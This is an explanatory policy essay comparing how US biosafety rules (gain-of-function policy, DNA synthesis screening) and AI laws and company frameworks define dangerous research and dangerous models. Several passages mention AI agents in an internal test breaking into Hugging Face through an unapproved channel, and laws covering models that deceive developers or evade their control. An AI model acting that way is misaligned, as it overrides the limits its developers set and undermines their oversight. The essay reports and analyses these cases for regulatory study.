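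A rule can avoid most of that forecasting by describing only the technique, as NIH did in its recombinant DNA guidelines after Asilomar. But a technique, like a name, is a rough guide to danger. The guidelines cover joining harmless pieces of DNA but may not cover growing a dangerous natural microbe. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

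### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

The Fink report's categories had little practical effect until late 2011, when two teams announced results that closely matched them. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States and Japan had each altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. NIH had funded both projects. H5N1 rarely spread between people, but it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. Doctors had probably missed many mild cases.

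Some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread easily among mammals, and supporters thought the experiments showed that the threat was real. They also thought the work might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds. Critics answered that surveillance was too patchy for such warnings to help much, and that a pandemic could start if the virus escaped from the laboratory or someone deliberately recreated it. The size of that danger was disputed, because the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air did not die.

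In December 2011 a government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help others repeat the work. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and supported publishing them, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both then appeared in full. Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they did not resume them until January 2013.

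This kind of bird flu was already a select agent, so the US laboratory had to follow the security rules on who could handle the virus and how. Those rules did not require anyone to consider whether this experiment was worth its risk. The board considered that question only after the work was finished, when the main option left was to withhold the results.

### From fifteen agents to pandemic pathogens

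On 29 March 2012, the US government issued a new policy that covered federal research only if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins, including H5N1, Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria, and was likely to have one of seven effects. Reviewers then had to judge whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. Officials might require a plan to reduce the risk, and if milder measures were not enough, they could classify the research or end its funding (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

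*New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) describes the requirements that grew out of this policy as a direct response to the bird flu dispute. A companion policy in 2014 made universities share responsibility for oversight. Federally funded scientists who worked with any of the 15 agents had to alert their institutions to potential problems, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

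Requiring both an agent and an effect kept the number of reviews small, but a project that met only one of these conditions could go unreviewed. The 15 listed agents did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, a related and often fatal disease. So when the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research in October 2014, it had to name both viruses separately, along with influenza.

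The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted rules for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The rules applied to research likely to create a microbe that could spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness, rather than to a list of agents. Klotz and Koblentz, two biosecurity analysts, thought the principles were reasonable but the review process needed strengthening.

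The department reviewed only a few projects under these rules in the first years. It did not review NIH-funded experiments in Wuhan, China, that altered bat coronaviruses and became notorious after COVID-19 appeared. NIH decided that the rules did not apply because nobody had shown that those bat viruses could infect people. That may have been a fair reading of the text, but it shows how an outcome-based rule can exempt work on a virus because its effect on people is unknown, even if the rule would cover the same work on a known human virus.

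The Wuhan studies helped prompt another revision. In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a policy that replaced those of 2012, 2014 and 2017. One part still combined a list of agents with a list of effects, but made both lists longer. The other covered work that could produce a "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential", whether or not the original microbe was on a list. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, officials chose this phrase because "gain of function" was somewhat vague. The policy brought more studies under special review, but University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than a proposal from the year before.

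Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024), of the *New York Times*, that it was clearer and more specific than the older guidance, but that he wanted the public to learn more about the projects under review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months.

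### The 2026 policy's seven outcomes

The replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026, uses the phrase "has the potential" as its standard of likelihood. The US government describes the policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". "Outcome-based" would be more exact, because officials ask whether research could lead to one of seven outcomes and whether serious consequences could follow, but do not combine likelihood and severity to calculate a risk. The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the effects in the 2012 policy.

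| Outcome | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent more harmful | Yes | Yes, and creating mirror organisms counts |
| Weakens immunity or a vaccine | Yes, unless medicine or farming justifies it | Yes, with no such exception in the wording |
| Resists treatment or escapes detection | Yes | Yes |
| Is more stable or spreads more easily | Yes | Yes |
| Infects different species or tissues | Yes | Yes |
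| Makes people, animals or plants more susceptible | Yes | Yes |
| Brings back an eradicated or extinct agent | Only an agent on the list of 15 | Any agent |
| **Agents covered** | **15** | **Any that can cause harm** |

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky virus research, points out that most of these categories go back to the Fink report. The larger change, in the bottom row, is that the government now defines a biological agent as almost any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, damage equipment or degrade natural resources, so a mould that rots stored grain would qualify.

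The definition is so broad that ordinary work can produce the listed outcomes. Vaccine manufacturers, for example, adapt influenza viruses to grow well in hens' eggs, which arguably changes what the virus infects. Such work stays outside the restrictions only because of the second condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The government's examples are an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses for an important farm product. Dangerous information can also count as such a consequence.

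That condition therefore largely determines which research the policy covers, as the list of 15 used to. It is a sensible test because it concerns the harm itself rather than the name of a microbe. But the policy doesn't state how likely harm must be to count as something that "could" happen, or how many deaths or dollars make it "significant". So two careful committees might agree about what an experiment will do to a bacterium and still disagree about whether the policy covers it.

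Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the room for judgement because no list can anticipate everything that biologists might do. He is right that lists have gaps, as SARS and mousepox showed. But many more people now have to check their work. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) advises institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding to expect to assess all their research in the field, including projects never considered risky.

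### Prohibited research and research that needs review

Earlier policies mostly required review, and officials could approve a dangerous project if they thought its benefits justified the risk. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which only might achieve one of them, can still receive funding after an independent review.

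Scientists must submit a plan to change their experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. The US government specifies that this is not a plan for doing such research safely. Reviewers check whether the plan will work. Their job is narrower than their predecessors' because they do not decide whether a dangerous experiment is worth doing. If a funded project starts to look like prohibited research anyway, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

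Benefits still have some role in the government's decision. A footnote to the definition of prohibited research says that some of this research will help to develop vaccines and treatments, and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the harm. But the government will not fund prohibited research in any case, so it is unclear what weighing the benefit would change. Officials may mean that a large enough benefit takes a project out of the prohibited category, but the policy does not say so, and a vaccine developer needs to know before applying for funding.

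The new federal review body should assess a project within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days in an emergency or for urgent national security work. It makes a recommendation to the funding agency, which decides. Because a single body now reviews projects for the whole government, an agency can no longer rely on its own reviewers. The body must also publish a yearly report, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 rules.

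The main check on scientists who wrongly declare their work safe is the yearly random audit. The body can examine at most a quarter of safety declarations. Even at that rate, a scientist who made three wrong declarations would have about a 42% chance of having none of them audited (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The policy sets no minimum, so the chance could be much higher.

Severe penalties make up for some of this. The government can withdraw current grants and bar offenders from new ones, and it may treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the whole university. It also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration could lead to a claim for damages. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise their scientists closely, but also a reason to discourage borderline projects that the review body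 would have approved.

Much of this system did not yet seem to be working in early December 2026. The review body was due by late October. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended in November. Neither the review body nor the guidance seemed to have been publicly announced, though officials may have done more in private. NIH will not process the projects it has paused until both are in place. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

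### Private money and computer design

A company that pays for its own experiments can legally do work that the government refuses to fund, as long as it obeys other laws such as the select agent rules. The 2026 policy strongly encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar safeguards. It warns that those that don't may find it harder to win federal grants or contracts later, but this gives no incentive to a company that never wants either.

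Universities that take federal money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research funded from other sources and report it to their main federal funder every year, but they do not have to stop it. The US government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such work would take a new statute, and a group of officials is to explore the options. Research is just as dangerous when a private investor funds it, so this limit reflects the government's powers rather than its view of the danger.

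The second gap is research that scientists do entirely on computers. They can build software that designs new forms of a biological agent, or use it to produce a design, without breaching the policy, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy therefore doesn't cover most work on AI models for biology. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

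There is a good argument for waiting until that point. A digital design cannot infect anyone, most of this software serves medicine, and turning a design into a living microbe takes a laboratory. But someone outside the federal funding system could make the agent from a published design. The government wants to prevent research from producing dangerous information, so it is odd to leave out research that produces only information. For now, it has asked a group of officials to monitor how AI and biology are developing together.

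### The government's reasons and the suspended projects

When the government released the policy, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya gave its main reasons in an article that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes. He argued that some research is too risky to pursue, and that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks and be accountable for how they report them. He also wrote that funding agencies would no longer judge their own projects. That is a fair criticism of the older system, in which the agency that wanted a project also helped decide whether it needed special review.

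Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, adds that even work with strong safeguards can carry inherent risk. The health department says the policy should not impede basic research and does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

The American Society for Microbiology objects that the government has defined several categories of research so broadly that ending work in them would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran says officials should first identify the gap that another review committee would fill. The Wuhan experiments exposed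 one such gap, because the earlier system had a review process but did not use it for them.

The most useful criticism comes from people who favour regulation. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) reported for *Science* that Lipsitch worried the policy could prove too loose or too strict. He had praised the 2024 rules for being specific, so his concern is vagueness rather than strictness. An agency could read "substantial risk" so narrowly that it prohibits almost nothing, or "could potentially" so widely that it sends ordinary work on infections to the review body. Nobody can tell which is more likely until the guidance appears.

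Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert, is harsher, telling Reardon she thinks the government intends the policy to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. She has no direct evidence of that intention, and Bhattacharya's stated aims contradict it. Whether the policy has a chilling effect is a separate question that is hard to answer, because the evidence would be proposals that scientists never write.

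Some evidence of overreach predates the policy. The 2025 executive order required agencies to suspend work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's translation of Reardon's report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so experts do not usually expect the bacterium to cause a sudden, dangerous epidemic. Some of the other suspensions puzzled scientists even more, because the projects involved antibodies, the proteins that fight infection, and did not use the viruses directly. NIH later suspended at least several more projects.

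Tuberculosis research shows what can happen when officials look at an outcome without closely examining its consequences. Drug resistance is a central problem in treating the disease, so scientists who study it may need to work with resistant bacteria, and resistance is on the government's list of outcomes. This may explain why so many of the projects were about tuberculosis, but it does not show that they were all harmless. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and a strain that no drug could treat would be a serious matter if it escaped. A reviewer would have to determine whether a particular experiment could produce such a strain or would only repeat a form of resistance already common in patients.

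The 40 projects are better evidence of how officials behave under a broad definition than of how the finished policy will work, because NIH suspended them before the independent body existed. That body might clear most of them. If it does so quickly, the suspensions will look like a damaging but temporary mistake. If the tuberculosis work is still on hold a year from now, Gronvall's fear will look much more justified.

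### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Scientists no longer have to obtain a microbe to study its genes. They can order DNA with a given sequence from a company or make short pieces themselves on a benchtop synthesizer. This gives governments another point at which to set limits. Before filling an order, suppliers can check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins.

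Epstein and colleagues trace the practice to screening software that private companies developed for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. In 2010, the government first advised suppliers to look for sequences from select agents, so screening began with the same weakness as the list. It flagged harmless genes if they came from a listed microbe and could miss a dangerous gene from an unlisted one. Guidance from 2023 moved towards "sequences of concern", which suppliers identify by whether they contribute to disease or toxicity. This criterion is closer to the harm, but applying it requires knowing what each gene does, and the function of many genes is unknown.

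The rules became firmer in 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone who received federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace that framework too. The new version came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027.

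Under the new policy, recipients of federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and test screening systems against them.

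Fifty nucleotides is very short, since a typical gene has a thousand or more. A low threshold catches more dangerous sequences, but it also produces more false matches to investigate, because short sequences are more likely to occur in harmless organisms too. The accuracy of screening therefore depends heavily on the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for finding them, which NIST will maintain. The government has given up its list of agents for laboratory research but still needs a list for DNA orders, because screening software works by comparing ordered sequences with listed ones.

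*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), written by Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praises much of this design. It singles out the rule that benchtop machines must refuse to print anything that an approved screening system has not authorised. The rule allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

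They object that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen, which is the gap in the title. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. People who want DNA for a weapon are unlikely to seek federal funding, so the policy is weakest against the buyers it is most important to stop. The select agent rules still apply to these buyers and cover some genetic material as well as whole microbes, but a supplier that does not screen its orders will not notice a violation.

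Severance and Jordan want Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into one law that binds every supplier. Their position has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of US companies that make DNA, signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The DNA companies have a commercial interest, because a law would impose the same costs on competitors that skip screening today. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). That risk is a reason to watch how officials write the standards, but it does not weaken the case for covering every supplier.

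A US law would not directly bind a foreign supplier with no American customers. Hopkins expects economic incentives to help, since foreign companies that want to sell in the United States would have to screen orders there and might then do so everywhere. But her argument depends on how much of the US market the rule covers. As long as it covers only buyers with federal money, a foreign supplier can sell to everyone else in the country without screening. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

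## How AI rules and company policies define dangerous systems

US biology rules identify dangerous research by organism, experiment or outcome. AI has no counterpart to the select agent list, because the same general-purpose model can draft a school play and search software for security flaws. Lawmakers and companies instead identify dangerous systems by what people use them for, how much computation went into them, who built them, what harm they could cause and what capabilities they have. Most rules combine several of these criteria.

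### Listed uses in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices and imposes heavier duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already need an independent safety check. Others are for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

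A list of uses makes sense where harm depends mainly on the setting. Software that ranks songs may work the same way as software that ranks job applicants, but only the second can keep someone from getting a job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems built for a single task, such as hiring or tenant screening, raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. Regulators can therefore write common rules for them. A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, but its provider must document that judgement and register the system.

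Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the list of high-risk systems, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission has to consider eleven factors. Several concern the people affected, such as how badly a system could harm them, whether they could realistically avoid it, and whether they have much less power than the organisation that uses it. Others concern the system, including how independently it acts, whether a person can overrule it, and how easily someone can correct the result. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and any protection that existing law already offers. It can take into account significant concerns about likely harm as well as past harm, so it can add a use before anyone has been harmed.

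These factors suit decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan. They omit how easily an attacker could misuse a system, the first item on Tucker's checklist. Annex III also depends on the provider's intended use. Providers do not intend chatbots for making weapons, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so a list of intended uses would miss both dangers. The Act deals with them through separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

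In July 2026, the EU postponed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*, from the leasing industry's trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that check compliance. A company can't easily show that its system is accurate enough when nobody has settled how to measure accuracy. That is a fair reason for delay, but people denied a loan by a listed system will go without the Act's full protection for 16 more months. The EU did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

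The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term now covers AI systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not software for convenience or efficiency. In a lift, it would cover a system that stops the doors from closing on a passenger but not one that only shortens waiting times. This change spares harmless software, but it gives more weight to the provider's own description of the product.

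The same law goes beyond intended use in its ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems not intended for it if the outcome is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and reasonable safeguards are missing. EU lawmakers thus accepted that a list of purposes is not enough when a general tool can easily do something its provider never advertised.

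### What training compute predicts

Most lawmakers who want to regulate general-purpose models have chosen to identify them by training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model. Article 51 of the AI Act, which the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

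A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token, or piece of text, that it learns from. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The model would exceed the EU threshold but would need about eight times as much compute to reach California's.

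*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the appeal of compute as a measure to research on scaling. Teams at Baidu and then OpenAI found that language models improved predictably as developers increased their size, training data and training compute. Later work showed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Compute therefore predicts a model's average performance fairly well relative to models built by similar methods, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing.

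Compute thresholds are practical because developers can estimate compute before training starts, which they cannot do for capabilities, and outsiders can check the estimate against the chips and electricity used. Large training runs are also so expensive that a high threshold exempts most companies.

The EU treats its training-compute threshold as a starting point. A developer can argue that a model above 10^25 floating-point operations does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The laws in the three US states cover every model above 10^26 operations and no others. This rule is easier to apply, but if the threshold is wrong, the law will cover too many models or too few.

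### Efficient and specialised models

Dangerous models can stay below a compute threshold because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a developer could match today's 10^26 model in four years with about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push many ordinary models above a fixed threshold, so it would also cover some that no longer deserve special attention.

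Gupta and Reddie point to the Chinese models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, which developers trained on chips that complied with US export controls. This is direct evidence against relying on hardware limits, but weaker evidence against training-compute thresholds, because a developer can reach any total amount of compute by running slower chips for longer.

Ukrainian forces use AI models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest portable hardware. These systems can help to destroy a target, but SB 53 and the AI Act were not written to control battlefield weapons. The military examples therefore show that compute is a poor measure of danger in general, but not that using it selects the wrong general-purpose models.

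A more serious gap concerns biological AI models, which are trained mainly on biological data to predict or design molecules, sequences or organisms. The three state laws cover only "foundation models", which must be trained on a broad data set, produce general output and adapt to many tasks. A model trained only on biological data could therefore fall outside them, however much compute it used. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state laws did not revive the lower threshold.

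Developers can also make a small model more capable by training it on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature later removed that provision. The state laws count the compute a developer uses to further train an existing model, which matters because developers now spend heavily on that stage. They do not count the compute a model uses while working on a task, although a model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer.

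Gupta and Reddie also object on political grounds. The US government announced compute-based rules for exporting AI chips and models in January 2025 and abandoned them within four months, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December, it approved sales of some advanced chips to customers in China. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could change course so easily because they had never defined the harm they were trying to prevent, so the rules became open to bargaining. This argument applies less to California, whose legislators paired the compute threshold with a definition of catastrophe.

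Someone must also keep thresholds current. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the threshold when advances in algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them.

### Revenue tests and the case for regulating firms

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a second threshold based on the company's revenue. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same figures.

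California requires all frontier developers to publish basic information about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need another law.

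A company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its AI is, though it is easy to check and indicates reasonably well whether the company can afford lawyers and safety staff. Under a revenue test, a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a model as capable as any on the market and owe only the basic duties, whereas a test based on spending would cover it. The start-up might even be more dangerous than an established rival if it had fewer people working on security.

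Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor who defends negligence liability, and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in 2025 that regulation should go further and cover frontier developers as companies, with their spending on AI research as one possible trigger. On this view, the risk depends on a company's overall conduct, including how well it protects its model weights, what it lets unreleased models do, and whether staff can raise concerns. Rules for individual models deal with these matters awkwardly because developers constantly retrain and combine models. Regulating the company would also give it less reason to keep a training run just under a threshold.

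The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument. The agents were taking an internal test, so a rule that applied only at a model's release would have come too late. SB 53 already requires large developers to manage risks from internal use, which shows that lawmakers can combine the approaches. But regulating firms does not solve the problem that, once a large developer publishes a model's weights, a much smaller company can modify the model and run it without the developer's safeguards.

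Illinois has the strongest check on companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from January 2028 each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and internal controls, and publish a redacted report. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that lawmakers considered before final passage barred the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from making payment depend on the result. Such an audit is more likely to reveal that a company ignored its own rules than that the rules were poor.

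### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
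- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Compute determines which models the law covers, and the definition describes what developers should look for. Its figures make it much more precise than the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" in the federal biology policy, although the cutoff of more than 50 injuries is arbitrary. It also sets a far lower threshold than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

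The single-incident condition excludes some large harms. If criminals used a model for 1,000 unrelated thefts of $2 million each, victims would lose $2 billion without any one theft approaching the limit. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but the law is unclear on this. SB 53 also excludes risk from information available elsewhere in much the same form, which is a simple test of marginal risk. Information available only from another company's foundation model does not qualify for this exception. Otherwise, each developer could excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's.

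The duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some security failures or losses of control that cause death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to produce it. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and reports of it do not suggest a billion dollars of damage. It would therefore probably count only under the provision on deception, and lawyers could dispute whether agents that used an unapproved channel had deceived anyone. Regulators have to learn from near misses, so a reporting rule that may not cover one of the clearest warnings so far is too narrow.

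New York adopted the same definition of catastrophe after revising its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

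| | New York, December 2025 | New York, final | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
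| Test for the largest developers | Compute spending | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time to report most critical incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

Levi and colleagues' July 2026 summary still gives New York's old threshold for a catastrophe, 100 people, but the amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets it at "more than fifty". The amendment also specifies that a fall in share prices is not property damage, so a stock market panic over an AI accident would not make the accident a catastrophe.

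New York lowered the number of victims needed for a harm to count as catastrophic, but gave up its only power to block the release of a dangerous model. The second change matters more because none of the three states directly forbids a developer from releasing a model after finding a catastrophic risk, though the developer must describe how it manages that risk. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, which could end that standard.

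### Capability thresholds at three companies

State lawmakers left the hardest definition to large developers, which must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but violations are harder to identify when a company's thresholds are vague.

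Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had such thresholds before the laws required them. The versions below are from 2026 for Anthropic and 2025 for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Company | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" in making known weapons. CB-2: significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage | None |
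| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats. Critical: enabling an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the work without people | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws. Critical: doing this against many of the best-defended systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind | Help for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds to expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on the same scale |

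OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for biological weapons and consider what a model adds to a person's abilities, but their baselines differ. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Anthropic specifies the person's education. Google DeepMind sets its threshold by expected harm, so its staff must estimate how many people would try an attack and how much damage they would do, as well as what the model can do. This approach is closer to a measure of risk, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

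The latest declared levels are hard to compare across companies. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it places at CB-1, the lower of its two levels. In the same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, its top level, in cybersecurity. These levels do not show that Astra is the more dangerous model overall, because they concern different harms and Anthropic has no cyber level.

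### When companies cannot rule a capability out

Companies often apply stronger safeguards before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had not determined whether the model had reached the relevant biological threshold, but could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. It may fail because testers asked the wrong questions, gave it poor tools or stopped too soon, and someone else may later get more out of it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test would miss that ability 30% of the time. If the test doesn't find the ability, there is still about a 7% chance that the model has it (0.06 ÷ 0.86). Few people would consider that low enough to rule out an ability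 that might contribute to an epidemic.

If a company adds safeguards to a harmless model, some biology students will get refusals to reasonable questions, but the company can relax the safeguards later. It may not be able to undo the harm from leaving them off a dangerous model. This is a reason to add safeguards when the danger is uncertain, but a weaker reason to withhold a model entirely, because everyone would then lose its benefits.

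Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a company that waited for proof would have to treat every model as dangerous. Companies therefore have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and none of the three state laws specifies this. The standard can also reward careless testing, because a company that tests hard will find more reasons for doubt than one that runs only a few easy tests. The public should read a precautionary level as a sign of the company's uncertainty, not as a finding that the model has the dangerous ability.

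### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without a threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks. Some accounts claim that Anthropic dropped its cyber category in 2026, which is only partly right because the rewrite removed a topic to investigate rather than a binding limit.

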